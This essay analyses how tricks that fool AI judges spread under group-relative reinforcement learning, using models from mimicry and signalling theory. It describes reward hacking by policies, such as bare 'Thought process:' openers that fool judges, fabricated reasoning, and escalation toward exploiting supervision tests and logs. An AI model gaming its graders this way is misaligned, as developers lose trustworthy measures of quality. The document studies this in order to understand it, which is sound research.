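# What happens to a trick that fools an AI judge when many policies learn it

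## Shared judges, and what it means for a trick to spread

Language model developers often need to grade text that a simple program can't, such as an essay or medical advice. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use another model, called a judge. The judge is either a language model or a smaller reward model trained to give text a numerical score, and its output is used as a score, a reward or a ranking. The model that writes the text is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt.

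AI judges make some systematic mistakes. A trick is a feature of a response that raises the judge's score without raising the response's true quality. Needless length and a confident tone can both be tricks. A policy that learns a trick early gains from it. Once nearly every response contains the trick, it may stop helping the policy, keep helping, or give way to something worse. Which of these happens depends on what "helping" means and where the trick has become common.

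### How a verdict becomes a reward

Language models first served as judges in evaluation. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues established them as a scalable substitute for human preference ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) notes that Zheng's group also catalogued the judges' biases toward answers in a certain position in the prompt, long answers, and their own writing.

An AI judge used for evaluation can easily be used for training too. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the usual reasoning for doing so: checking a response is often easier than writing one, and model verdicts often agree with human verdicts more than 80% of the time. In the set-up they studied, the judge reads a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, then replies YES or NO. The policy receives a reward of 1 for YES and 0 for NO.

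Many tasks have no reference answer. For these, developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the question at hand. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary judging, where the criteria are usually implicit. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes as its reference a common configuration in which the judge considers one criterion at a time, writes a critique and then answers True or False. The reward is roughly the satisfied criteria's share of the total weight. The paper also uses judges in best-of-N selection, where the policy writes several answers and the judge picks one. A trick can succeed there too, even though the policy isn't being trained.

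At least one large developer has moved far in this direction. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it had replaced conventional reward models with a rubric-guided judge for hard-to-verify tasks. The policy itself serves as the judge, and training improves its ability to generate answers and its ability to judge them together.

### Why judges can be gamed

Reward hacking is the general name for what goes wrong. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define it as training that shifts a policy towards responses that maximize the measured reward while degrading what the developers actually wanted. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. (A trick need not lower quality. It is enough that the score rises and the quality does not.)

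Wang and colleagues trace the problem to lost information. A judge has to reduce truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to one number, so very different responses can get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may score the same, and if the fabricated argument is easier to produce, training tends to favour it. Replacing human raters with a model makes grading cheaper, but the reward then has that model's blind spots.

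Some of these blind spots are crude. Zhao and colleagues found that some judges approved the bare words "Thought process:" in well over half of cases. They had noticed the problem when one of their training runs collapsed into stock openers. Using a larger judge does not reliably help, since larger judges were often easier to fool in the same tests. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reviews a study in which policies easily hacked non-reasoning judges. Policies trained with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict did well even under a separate reference judge, though partly by writing adversarial outputs.

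### One step of group-relative training

Much of the experimental evidence on spreading tricks comes from runs that use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or group-relative training for short. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Any method of this kind needs a way to tell whether a score is good or bad for its prompt, since 0.7 may be good on a hard problem but bad on an easy one. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected score, while group-relative training compares the policy's responses to the same prompt with each other.

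In each step, the policy writes several responses to one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and recent experiments often use eight. The judge scores each response. The training program then calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. It adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a cap that typically keeps the change in any token's probability within about 20% per step. The slightly altered policy then writes the next batch.

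Verma's example has four answers to a mathematics question, two right and two wrong, with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1.

*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) explains that every token of a response receives the same advantage. If a stock phrase at the start of a response accounts for the whole reward, the sentences after it are still reinforced as much as the phrase.

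The method also gives the policy nothing to learn from when all responses in a group score the same, because every advantage is then zero. This is common even when nothing is wrong. Verma reports a run on hard competition mathematics in which 70% of steps showed no reward and no loss. The run was healthy, but it looked so broken that Verma had already written the order to stop it. The policy was failing whole groups of problems together and learning steadily from the mixed ones. Coarse verdicts make ties more likely. When Zhang and colleagues replaced True/False verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, the fraction of completely tied groups fell in seven of eight settings.

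In many experiments the judge is frozen, meaning it stays the same while the policy changes. But developers can choose to update it. *DeepSeekMath* described an iterative variant in which they keep training the reward model on the policy's latest responses, mixed with 10% of older data.

### Three things that "payoff" can mean

The simplest measure of payoff is the raw score that the judge gives to a response containing the trick. The advantage measures how far that score exceeds the scores of the rest of the group, and the training step acts on the advantage.

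The gain from switching is the expected payoff of using the trick minus the expected payoff of an honest attempt, at a given share. An honest attempt is a response that tries to do the task, successfully or not, without using the trick. The share is the fraction of responses (or of competing agents) that use the trick.

Suppose a frozen judge gives every response with the trick 0.9 and every honest attempt 0.5, and the policy writes eight responses per prompt. As more of those eight use the trick, the numbers change as follows.

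| Responses with the trick, out of 8 | Raw score of the trick | Group mean | Advantage of the trick | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | +2.65 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.70 | +1.00 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.85 | +0.38 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.4 |

The trick's raw score stays the same throughout, while its advantage falls from 2.65 to zero. The trick still works, since a response that went back to honest work would score 0.4 lower, but someone who watched only the advantage might conclude that it had stopped working. The third row shows how training would treat an honest response. The one honest attempt among seven tricks has an advantage of −2.65, so training pushes it down as strongly as it pushed the first trick up. The advantage in the last row is zero only because every response in the group has the same score.

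The gain from switching therefore shows whether a trick is still worth using. The economist Thomas Schelling used the same quantity in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), which considers either-or choices whose payoff depends on how many other people make them, such as whether a hockey player wears a helmet. He drew a payoff curve for each option on one chart, with the number of others choosing one of the options along the bottom. The vertical distance between the curves is what a person gains by switching.

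Schelling's charts also show that the two curves can fall together. Everyone then ends up worse off than if all had chosen differently, yet nobody can do better by changing alone. A fall in a trick's raw score therefore doesn't show that the trick has lost its advantage, since the scores of honest attempts may be falling at the same rate. In some of Schelling's cases the gap between the curves narrows as more people choose the individually better option, and in others it widens.

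Biologists call it frequency dependence when the benefit of a behaviour changes with how common it is. The dependence is negative if the benefit falls as the behaviour becomes more common, as can happen to harmless animals that copy the warning colours of dangerous ones, and positive if the benefit grows.

In the table, the gain from switching does not depend on the share because of two assumptions: the judge is frozen, and it scores each response on its own. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows why the second assumption matters. Subtracting the group mean steadies training without changing the expected update, provided each response's reward depends only on that response. If the reward also depends on the other responses, as with a bonus for being different from them, the subtraction changes what the policy is training towards.

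### Where a trick can be common

Within one prompt's group, a share of one half means that four of the eight responses use the trick. For a whole policy, the share is an average over prompts, so one half can describe quite different situations. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model against judges with known flaws and tracked each trick's share of the 256 responses in a training step, eight for each of 32 prompts. Suppose 128 of the 256 use the trick from the table. If every group contains four of them, each of those responses has an advantage of +1, and training makes the trick more likely on every prompt. If all the responses in 16 groups use the trick and none in the other 16 do, every advantage is zero and the scores don't push the policy in either direction. One would expect this second pattern from a trick that suits only one kind of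 prompt.

A trick can also spread among independent agents that face the same judge, such as policies that rival developers train against one reward model, or job applicants whose letters pass through one screening system. The trick may appear in practically every response from one developer's policy and still be rare among the agents as a whole. Biologists would say that it has reached fixation in that policy.

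The trick also spreads differently between separate agents than within one policy. A single policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so reinforcing the trick on one prompt can spread it to others. Separate agents each have to discover the trick or copy it.

Training one policy also differs mathematically from training several that interact. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which compares game theory with reinforcement learning, points out that a single learner has one objective to improve, while several learners generally have no common quantity that they all optimize. Their behaviour may not settle. In one of the paper's worked examples, two learners playing rock-paper-scissors against each other drift steadily away from the balanced mix of moves. Evidence from one policy's training run therefore does not automatically carry over to a market of competing agents,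 especially when the judge compares them with each other.

### Vanishing, persisting and escalating payoffs

A trick loses its advantage if the gain from switching to it falls to zero or below as it spreads. In the example, the 0.4 gain would disappear if a retrained judge marked the trick down to 0.5. It would also disappear, without any repair to the judge, if the policy became good enough at the task for honest attempts to earn 0.9.

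The payoff persists if the gain from switching to the trick stays positive, even at fixation, when all other policies already use it. The table shows such a case, although a training dashboard would show advantages of zero.

A trick escalates if the policy uses more of it, for instance by padding its answers more and more, or if a stronger trick replaces it. Lyu and colleagues explain replacement in terms of acceptance rates, where an acceptance rate is the probability that the judge approves a given kind of response. Once most responses in each group use the trick, the group mean is close to the trick's acceptance rate. After that, training can reinforce only responses that the judge accepts more often, and the policy must already produce them occasionally.

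A new trick may need only a small edge over the old one. If seven responses in a group use the old trick and score 0.9, and one uses a new trick and scores 0.95, the new trick has an advantage of +2.65. The old trick had the same advantage when only one response used it and beat the honest attempts by 0.4, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the difference. A noisy judge could obscure such a small edge, and some versions of the method leave out the division. With the division and a consistent judge, training strongly pushes a policy that already relies on one trick towards any slightly better one.

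A monitor that counts only the old trick can record escalation as an improvement, because the old trick's share drops when a stronger one takes over. Wang and colleagues arrange the possible successors in four levels. Tricks at the lowest level exploit surface features such as length and flattery. Those at the second use fabricated reasoning, those at the third exploit weaknesses of the particular judge, and those at the highest exploit the tests and logs that people use to supervise the system. Wang and colleagues expect more capable policies to reach the higher levels, but their examples come from many different systems and do not trace a single policy through all four.

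## Models of deceptive signals from biology and economics

Many models of deceptive signals in biology and economics predict that a deception benefits the deceiver less as it becomes more common. The best-known example is Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species gains protection by looking like a harmful one, called the defended species or the "model" (unrelated to AI models). A predator that has had a bad meal avoids everything with the same warning pattern, including the harmless mimics. The predator is the receiver, meaning whoever acts on a signal.

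### The predator's decision

A predator that meets an animal with the warning pattern can attack it or leave it alone. Attacking a mimic yields a meal worth *b*, attacking a defended animal costs *c*, and leaving yields nothing. Let *p* be the fraction of animals with the pattern that are mimics. Sherratt and O'Neill (2023), in *Signal detection models as contextual bandits*, give the general rule for a receiver in this position. Attacking pays on average if

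*p*·*b* − (1 − *p*)·*c* > 0,

which is the same as *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). In their version *p* depends on the animal's appearance. If the mimicry is perfect, appearance can't help the predator, and *p* is simply the mimics' fraction.

Suppose attacking a defended animal harms the predator four times as much as a meal benefits it, so that *b* = 1 and *c* = 4. The threshold is then 4/5. Even if three in four animals with the pattern are harmless, the predator loses 0.25 per attack on average, so it does better to leave them all alone. Once mimics exceed 80%, it should attack them all, including the defended ones.

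The threshold rises with the harm a mistake does. It is 90% if a mistake does nine times as much harm as a meal does good, and 50% if the two are equal. A predator that fears a mistake more should therefore tolerate more mimics, and cruder ones. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested this on people, who received either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration when they "attacked" an image that stood for defended prey. The results fitted the prediction that poorer imitations can survive when mistakes are more harmful. Predators can also reduce the harm by tasting prey cautiously, which *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* (2022) describes as a possible response to warning colours that have become unreliable. If tasting cut the harm from four times the value of a meal to half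 its value, the threshold would fall from 80% to 33%.

Real receivers have to learn where the threshold is. Sherratt and O'Neill showed 36 volunteers 50 grey circles each. Accepting a good circle earned a point, accepting a bad one lost a point, and the shade of grey hinted at which was which. The volunteers did not behave as if they knew the best cut-off from the start. The rule that best explained their choices, called softmax, makes the chance of accepting rise smoothly with the expected payoff. The table below applies a strict threshold and a softmax rule to the 4-to-1 case. (The softmax rule needs a "temperature", which sets how gradual the rise is. It is 0.5 here, for illustration.)

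| Mimics among animals with the pattern | Average payoff of an attack | Strict rule | Chance of attack under softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −3.0 | leave | 0.2% |
| 50% | −1.5 | leave | 5% |
| 80% | 0 | indifferent | 50% |
| 90% | +0.5 | attack | 73% |
| 100% | +1.0 | attack | 88% |

A mimic's protection weakens as mimics become more common, an effect called negative frequency dependence. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (Falk, Webster and Rubenstein, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which Brower fed starlings mealworms, some of them dipped in bitter quinine. Almost all the mimics of the bitter mealworms survived when they were rare, and fewer did as their proportion rose.

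Learning can also delay the decline, because a receiver that rejects something never finds out what it was, both in the volunteers' task and in nature. A predator that avoids all animals with a certain pattern gets no evidence that most of them are now harmless. The mimics stay safe until the predator forgets, gets hungry or makes a mistake.

### When a mixture is stable

A disguise can keep spreading even as its payoff falls. Falk and colleagues' condition for a stable mixture of two forms is that each form does better than the other when it is rare. On a graph of both forms' success against the frequency of one, the two curves have to cross.

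Suppose some members of a harmless species have the warning pattern and others are plain. Under the softmax rule in the table, a predator attacks 88% of the animals it knows to be harmless. It attacks a smaller share of the animals with the pattern, unless all of them are mimics. The pattern's advantage therefore shrinks as mimics become more common, but it lasts until every member of the harmless species has the pattern.

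Mimics and plain animals can coexist only if being plain has some compensating benefit. If predators find plain animals only half as often, for example, a plain animal's risk falls from 88% to 44%. Predators attack the pattern at that rate when mimics make up about 78% of the animals that have it. Plain animals survive better and become more common when the share of mimics is above 78%, and mimics do when it is below, so the share tends to return to that level.

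Falk and colleagues describe a hummingbird, the white-necked jacobin, that may work this way. Females that look like males get better access to nectar, but their bright plumage attracts predators to the nest. The danger at the nest is the same however many females look like males, so it can't by itself keep both kinds of female in the population. But the benefit of the disguise shrinks as more females have it, and the mixture settles where the benefit no longer outweighs the danger. *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population* (Shine, Brown and Goiran, 2022) reports 18 years of field counts that fit such a balance.

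A disguise can also reach fixation because mimics are scarce compared with the defended species. With a strict threshold of 80% mimics, 20 defended animals can protect up to 80 mimics. If the harmless species has only 50 members, all of them can have the pattern and still be safe. The predator's response depends directly on the proportion of mimics among animals with the pattern, not on how much of the harmless species is disguised. Falk and colleagues note that in many mimetic species every individual is a mimic.

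### Ratio or absolute number

The threshold rule depends on the ratio of mimics to defended animals, but Honma, Takakura and Nishida (2008), in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, found that this ratio may matter much less when predators have plenty of other food.

In Honma and colleagues' simulation, a predator keeps an estimate of the value of prey with the pattern, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each meal moves the estimate towards the value of what it has just eaten. Between meals the predator slowly forgets, and the estimate drifts back up to 1. The predator attacks only if the estimate at least equals the value it can expect from other prey. In the main runs, defended prey were worth 0.2 and highly palatable mimics 0.8. They ran 5,000 simulated predators through 1,000 time intervals under each set of conditions.

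When other prey offered 0.8 or more, even highly palatable mimics did not increase the risk to the defended species. The protection of both species depended mostly on the absolute density of defended prey. As other food became scarcer, palatable mimics began to harm the defended species, and when it was very scarce, even moderately unpalatable mimics did.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that each meal moves the predator's estimate halfway to the value of the prey, that forgetting closes 2% of the remaining gap to 1 in each interval, and that other prey are worth 0.8. The predator starts attacking when its estimate climbs back to 0.8. Mimics are also worth 0.8, so eating them doesn't change the estimate, and the predator keeps attacking until it eats a defended animal. That meal cuts the estimate to 0.5, and it takes about 45 intervals to return to 0.8. If the predator meets a defended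 animal in 20% of intervals, it leaves about nine alone for each one it attacks, so the risk to defended animals is about 10%. If it meets them in 40% of intervals, the risk is about 5%, and neither figure depends on the number of mimics.

The calculation changes if other prey offer only 0.5, because the predator then resumes attacking once its estimate recovers to 0.5. A defended animal cuts the estimate to 0.35, and recovery takes about 13 intervals. If the predator eats two mimics first, its estimate rises to about 0.73. A defended animal then cuts it only to 0.46, and the predator attacks again about four intervals later. When the alternatives are poor, mimics therefore shorten the time a predator stays away after encountering a defended animal.

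This doesn't contradict the threshold rule, which assumed that a predator gets nothing if it leaves an animal alone. When other food is available, a predator should attack only if prey with the pattern are worth more on average than that food. If defended prey are worth 0.2 and mimics 0.8, the average stays below 0.8 unless all of them are mimics, so a fully informed predator with alternatives worth 0.8 would never attack. If the alternatives were worth 0.5, it would attack once mimics exceeded 50%.

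Many experiments seem to contradict the simulation, because predators attacked more when mimics were more common. Honma and colleagues point out that these experiments kept the total number of prey constant. In a batch of 100, raising the number of mimics from 20 to 80 cuts the number of defended prey from 80 to 20. More attacks could result from the higher ratio of mimics to defended prey or from the loss of 60 defended animals, and this design can't separate the two causes. When Honma and colleagues imitated the design in their simulation, the risk rose even in conditions where mimics were otherwise harmless.

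A better test keeps the number of defended prey constant and adds mimics. Honma and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which birds had enough other food and the mimics did not increase attacks, but a single experiment is weak support for a general rule. Later evidence suggests that mimics can do harm. In *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis* (2026), lizards that had learned to avoid defended ants started eating them again after eating palatable mimics from neighbouring bowls.

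### When everyone with the signal is defended

In Müllerian mimicry, two or more defended species share a warning pattern. None is bluffing, so *p* is zero and a predator never benefits from attacking. They are still at risk from predators that haven't learned this yet.

The classic theory assumes that predators kill a fixed number of animals while learning to avoid each pattern. If they kill 50, a population of 100 with its own pattern loses half its members, while a population of 1,000 loses 5%. If the small population adopts the large one's pattern, the 50 deaths are spread over 1,100 animals and the risk falls to about 4.5% for both. A signal therefore protects each animal better as it becomes more common (positive frequency dependence), so a rare new pattern is at a disadvantage even if it is just as honest.

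Warning patterns can vary within an area, even though this reasoning predicts that each area would end up with only one. *Independent Major‐Effect Loci and Limited Trait Associations Characterize Warning Colour Variation* (2026) lists pressures that could preserve variety, including mate choice and differences between seasons. The review *Diversity in warning coloration* describes a case in which the survival of two moth colours depended on which bird species lived nearby.

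Batesian mimics can also break up an honest shared signal. Casey, Massey and Mishra (2020), in *HOW SIGNALING GAMES EXPLAIN MIMICRY AT MANY LEVELS*, simulated predators that avoid any prey whose markings are close enough to a reference pattern. Without mimics, toxic prey and predators soon settled on a common pattern and kept to it. When harmless prey could evolve towards the same pattern, the predators changed which markings they avoided, and the prey followed. This chase could destroy the original convention.

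### Signals that low-quality senders can't afford

Economists have mostly asked what keeps a signal honest. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models employers who can't directly observe an applicant's ability, so they set wages based on what they believe a signal such as education means. Applicants decide whether the signal is worth its cost, and employers then keep or revise their beliefs based on their experience with the people they hire. In equilibrium, applicants respond to the wages in ways that confirm the employers' beliefs.

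A signal is informative in equilibrium if it costs low-ability applicants more than able ones. Suppose employers pay a premium of 10 to applicants who send a signal that costs able applicants 4 and the others 15. Only the able applicants send it, so employers are right to believe that those who send it are able. Economists call this a separating equilibrium.

If a new tool cuts both costs by 90%, to 0.4 and 1.5, everyone finds the signal worth sending, and it no longer separates high-quality senders from low-quality ones. This outcome is called pooling. Signal erosion is a signal's loss of information about quality once low-quality senders can produce it at low cost. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, apply the same reasoning to written job applications, which language models have made almost effortless to write.

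Under pooling, applicants may still need to send the signal. If half of them are able, employers who can't tell them apart will pay an average premium of 5. An applicant who omits the signal may look like a low-ability one and get nothing, so sending it is still worth 0.4 or even 1.5. Able applicants now net 4.6, compared with 6 before the tool arrived, but none of them gains by stopping alone. If employers ignore the signal, applicants who send it bear its cost and get nothing in return. The signal is equally uninformative in both cases, but an applicant gains by switching to it only in the first.

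In a broad class of signalling models, honesty is stable if a low-quality sender would lose more by sending a false signal than it would gain. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proves that the cost to honest senders in equilibrium has no effect on this stability. The signal can cost them nothing, or even benefit them, so the theory's common summary, "costly signals are honest", is wrong as a general rule. In the example, able applicants could enjoy producing the signal and it would still be reliable, provided that it cost the others more than 10.

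Signalling can also fall between separation and pooling. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, study a game in which a parent decides whether to feed a young animal that may be needy or healthy. The young animal can send a signal, which reduces its payoff by *c*. Food is worth *a* to a needy animal and a smaller amount, *b*, to a healthy one. Giving up the food reduces the parent's payoff by *d*, and because the two are related, the young animal counts a fraction *k* of that loss as its own. Fully honest signalling is possible only if *c* + *kd* lies between *b* and *a*, so that the signal is worth sending only for needy animals.

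If the signal's cost is too low for that, a "hybrid" equilibrium can arise, in which healthy animals sometimes send the signal and parents sometimes ignore it. Each side's behaviour leaves the other indifferent between its options. A healthy animal is indifferent when parents respond to the signal with probability *c*/(*b* − *kd*). If *b* − *kd* is 0.5, parents respond 20% of the time when the signal costs 0.1 and 2% of the time when it costs 0.01. As the cost approaches zero, so does the probability that parents respond, and the equilibrium gradually approaches pooling instead of failing at a single point.

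Kane and Zollman also checked which outcomes evolution is likely to reach. They generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which fully honest signalling was possible and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the versions, hardly any starting populations evolved honest signalling. The partly honest hybrid evolved considerably more often in a comparable set of games. A signal that is sometimes wrong may therefore be normal rather than a sign of imminent collapse.

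### Lying and believing

These models show which equilibria a population can reach. In *When Less is More*, Vieira and Fontanari (2025) model how a population changes when senders and receivers both adapt, and find that it may never reach an equilibrium.

In their game, a sender sees the result of a coin toss and either reports it truthfully or lies. A receiver either believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins by ending up with the right answer, and otherwise the sender wins. A sender gains *b*ₛ for winning and loses *c*ₛ for losing, and the corresponding amounts for a receiver are *b*ᵣ and *c*ᵣ. If a fraction *y* of receivers are believers, a liar's average payoff is (*b*ₛ + *c*ₛ)(2*y* − 1) higher than a truth-teller's.

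The share of liars does not appear in this formula, so lying does better than telling the truth whenever more than half of the receivers are believers. Liars hurt themselves only indirectly. Once more than half of the senders lie, disbelief becomes the better choice, and more receivers stop believing. When believers become a minority, truth-telling does better than lying. Liars then decline until belief is the better choice again, and the cycle restarts.

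In an infinitely large population, the cycle goes on forever. If the stakes are equal, and 60% of senders lie and 60% of receivers believe at the start, both proportions swing between 36% and 64%. The game has a balance point at which half of the senders lie and half of the receivers believe, but the population does not converge on it.

Finite populations behave differently. Vieira and Fontanari simulated populations in which each player occasionally compares its result with that of another player in the same role and may copy that player's strategy if it did better. Chance fluctuations eventually eliminate one strategy on each side. The side with less at stake adapts more slowly and tends to win. If senders adapt faster, they are likely to settle on one strategy first, and receivers can then adopt the best reply. In one such run, the liars died out, then believers took over and the receivers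 won. If receivers adapt faster, they get stuck with one strategy and senders exploit it. As populations grow, the slower side becomes almost certain to win.

The game is more adversarial than most communication because senders and receivers have completely opposed interests. It also lets a receiver who knows that a sender is lying recover the truth by reversing the report. Neither condition holds for job applicants or language models, many of which gain by being good at the task. The game is more useful for showing that the payoff of lying depends on how receivers respond, and that a delayed response can produce cycles instead of a steady decline.

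### Applying the models to AI judges

None of these works is about AI judges, so the comparison in this table is an inference.

| In the models | In AI judging | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Predator, employer or other receiver | The judge, together with the developer who can retrain it | The judge itself gains and loses nothing |
| Warning pattern or other signal | A feature that the judge rewards, such as a confident tone | The feature may never have indicated quality |
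| Defended animals, able applicants | Good responses with the feature | Good responses may lack it |
| Mimics, low-ability applicants, liars | Poor responses that get a higher score because of the feature | One policy can produce both good and poor responses |
| Meal gained by attacking a mimic | Benefit of rejecting a poor response | The developer or user gets the benefit |
| Cost of attacking a defended animal | Cost of rejecting a good response | The developer or user pays it |
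| Other prey | Other responses that the developer could use | This applies to selection more than to training |
| Cost of sending the signal | How hard it is to produce the feature | Training may not charge the policy for effort |
| A predator's learning | Retraining the judge on responses of known quality | A frozen judge does not learn |
| Reproduction or imitation | Training that makes rewarded responses more probable, or developers copying each other | Training on one prompt also changes behaviour on others |

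The threshold rule also applies to a judge that the developer keeps well calibrated. A predator that avoids the pattern is trusting the signal, much as a judge does when it gives credit for a confident tone. Giving that credit risks rewarding poor responses, while withholding it risks rejecting good ones. If rejecting a good response is four times as bad as rewarding a poor one, the judge should keep giving credit until 80% of confident responses are poor. For medical advice, rewarding a poor response may well be the worse error by the same ratio, in which case the judge should stop at 20%.

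The percentage in this rule differs from the trick's share as defined earlier. Suppose that 40 of 100 responses use an unjustified confident tone and another 10 are confident and good. The trick's share is 40%, but 80% of the confident responses are poor. If 60 good responses were confident instead of 10, the share would still be 40%, but only 40% of confident responses would be poor. A trick that imitates something many good responses do should therefore last longer against a judge that learns. By contrast, no good response consists only of the words "Thought process:", which fooled some judges in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. A judge that learned from its mistakes should reject such a response even when it is rare.

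Honma's result suggests that a learning judge's reaction to a feature might depend on either the ratio of good to poor responses that have it or the number of good ones the judge has seen. Group-relative training can't easily separate the two, because its group size is usually fixed. In a group of eight where every response has the feature, each extra poor response replaces a good one, just as in the experiments with a fixed number of prey. A clean test would add poor examples to the judge's training data while holding the number of good ones constant.

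Spence's condition helps predict which features will fail as signals. A confident tone takes a language model almost no effort and is about as easy to produce for a wrong answer as for a right one, so it soon stops separating good answers from bad ones once a policy trains against it. A well-designed hidden test is harder to pass with a wrong answer, because the policy has to find some way around the test. Making a feature harder to produce for every response, for example by requiring long explanations, does not help separate good responses from poor ones unless the added difficulty is greater for the poor ones.

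All the predictions of decay assume that the receiver's errors harm someone who then responds to them. A starling tastes the quinine, and an employer eventually discovers that a new hire can't do the job. An AI judge gets no such feedback from accepting or rejecting a response unless a person or a separate test establishes how good the response was. The developer can then retrain the judge, and the trick may no longer be rewarded, but that depends on what the developer measures and when the developer acts.

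In the lying game, the slower side usually wins because it eventually changes its strategy to exploit an opponent that has stopped changing. A frozen judge is as slow as possible, but it can't do this because it never changes. If more than half of the receivers are believers and their number is fixed, the proportion of liars in the game's equations always rises towards 100%, and liars gain as much from lying at the end as they did at the beginning.

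## The mathematics of a spreading trick in group-relative training

A frozen judge doesn't change as a trick becomes common, so the trick's benefit depends on the training method and on how often the judge approves the alternatives. With yes/no verdicts, simple algebra gives that benefit however common the trick is.

### The advantage at each share

Let *x* be the trick's share of the policy's responses to a prompt. The judge approves a response that uses the trick with probability *a* and an honest attempt with probability *b*. Approved responses score 1 and the others 0, so the mean score in a large group is

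*q* = *xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*.

The standard deviation, by which training divides each score's distance from the mean, is √(*q*(1 − *q*)). Because *a* − *q* = (1 − *x*)(*a* − *b*) and *b* − *q* = −*x*(*a* − *b*), the expected advantages are

trick: (1 − *x*)(*a* − *b*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

honest attempt: −*x*(*a* − *b*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

and the trick's lead over the honest attempt is the difference between them, (*a* − *b*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

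Suppose the judge approves the trick 90% of the time and honest attempts 20% of the time.

| Share of the trick | Group mean | Trick's advantage | Honest attempt's advantage | Trick's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.21 | +1.71 | −0.02 | 1.73 |
| 10% | 0.27 | +1.42 | −0.16 | 1.58 |
| 50% | 0.55 | +0.70 | −0.70 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 0.83 | +0.19 | −1.68 | 1.86 |
| 99% | 0.89 | +0.02 | −2.24 | 2.26 |

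As the trick spreads, the reward for using it falls almost to zero and the penalty for not using it grows. Training therefore mostly reinforces the trick at first, and later mostly discourages honest attempts.

The lead never reverses, because it is *a* − *b* divided by a positive number, and neither *a* nor *b* depends on *x*. In Batesian mimicry, by contrast, a disguise can stop benefiting the mimic as it spreads. The lead does change in size, because the standard deviation is largest when the judge approves half of the group. The lead is smallest (1.40) at a share of 43% and approaches 2.33 as the share nears 100%. Versions of the method that don't divide by the standard deviation give a constant lead of 0.7, the gain in raw score from switching.

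The same formulas apply to a second trick that appears after the first has taken over, when the group mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3. A new trick with an acceptance rate of 95% has an expected advantage of 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17, which is a tenth of the first trick's advantage when it was rare. A judge that gives consistent numerical scores would make the better trick stand out much more clearly, as in the earlier example with scores of 0.9 and 0.95. With yes/no verdicts, a slightly better trick needs many more samples to take over.

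### From advantage to spread

Biologists often describe competition between behaviours with the replicator equation. A behaviour's share grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average:

d*x*/d*t* = *x* · (payoff of the trick − average payoff).

Advantages average zero within a group, so the bracket is just the trick's advantage. Substituting the formula gives

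d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*a* − *b*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

If *a* is greater than *b*, the right-hand side is positive at every share between 0 and 1, so there is no balance point in between.

Group-relative training follows a slightly different law, in which the factor *x*(1 − *x*) is squared. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this law for a policy that chooses between two kinds of response. One factor of *x*(1 − *x*) arises because the policy learns about the trick by comparing it with the alternative, and few comparisons are possible when either is rare. The other arises because training adjusts the policy's internal scores (logits), and a given change in a logit barely moves a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. A method that limited how far each step moved the response probabilities would follow the ordinary replicator equation.

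The difference matters most at the start. In the example, the trick spreads 21 times as fast at a share of 50% as at 1% under the replicator equation, and about 520 times as fast with the squared factor. A rare trick therefore spreads very slowly even though its advantage is highest then, so a developer can't conclude from a curve that stays flat for hundreds of steps that the trick isn't being rewarded. According to Rad and colleagues, the cap on how much a token's probability can change doesn't alter this if the steps are small.

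Because of the squared factor, a trick's starting share affects how it fares against equally good tricks, as well as when it takes over. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analysed a policy that mixes several fixed strategies and learns only how much weight to give each. They proved that every strategy with less than the maximum reward eventually disappears. If two strategies tie for the maximum, the one that starts with more weight pulls further ahead, because the training signal for a strategy's logit is its weight times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The logit of a trick with a 2% share therefore rises twice as fast as that of an equally good trick with a 1% share. Under the replicator equation, the second trick's share would stay at half the first's.

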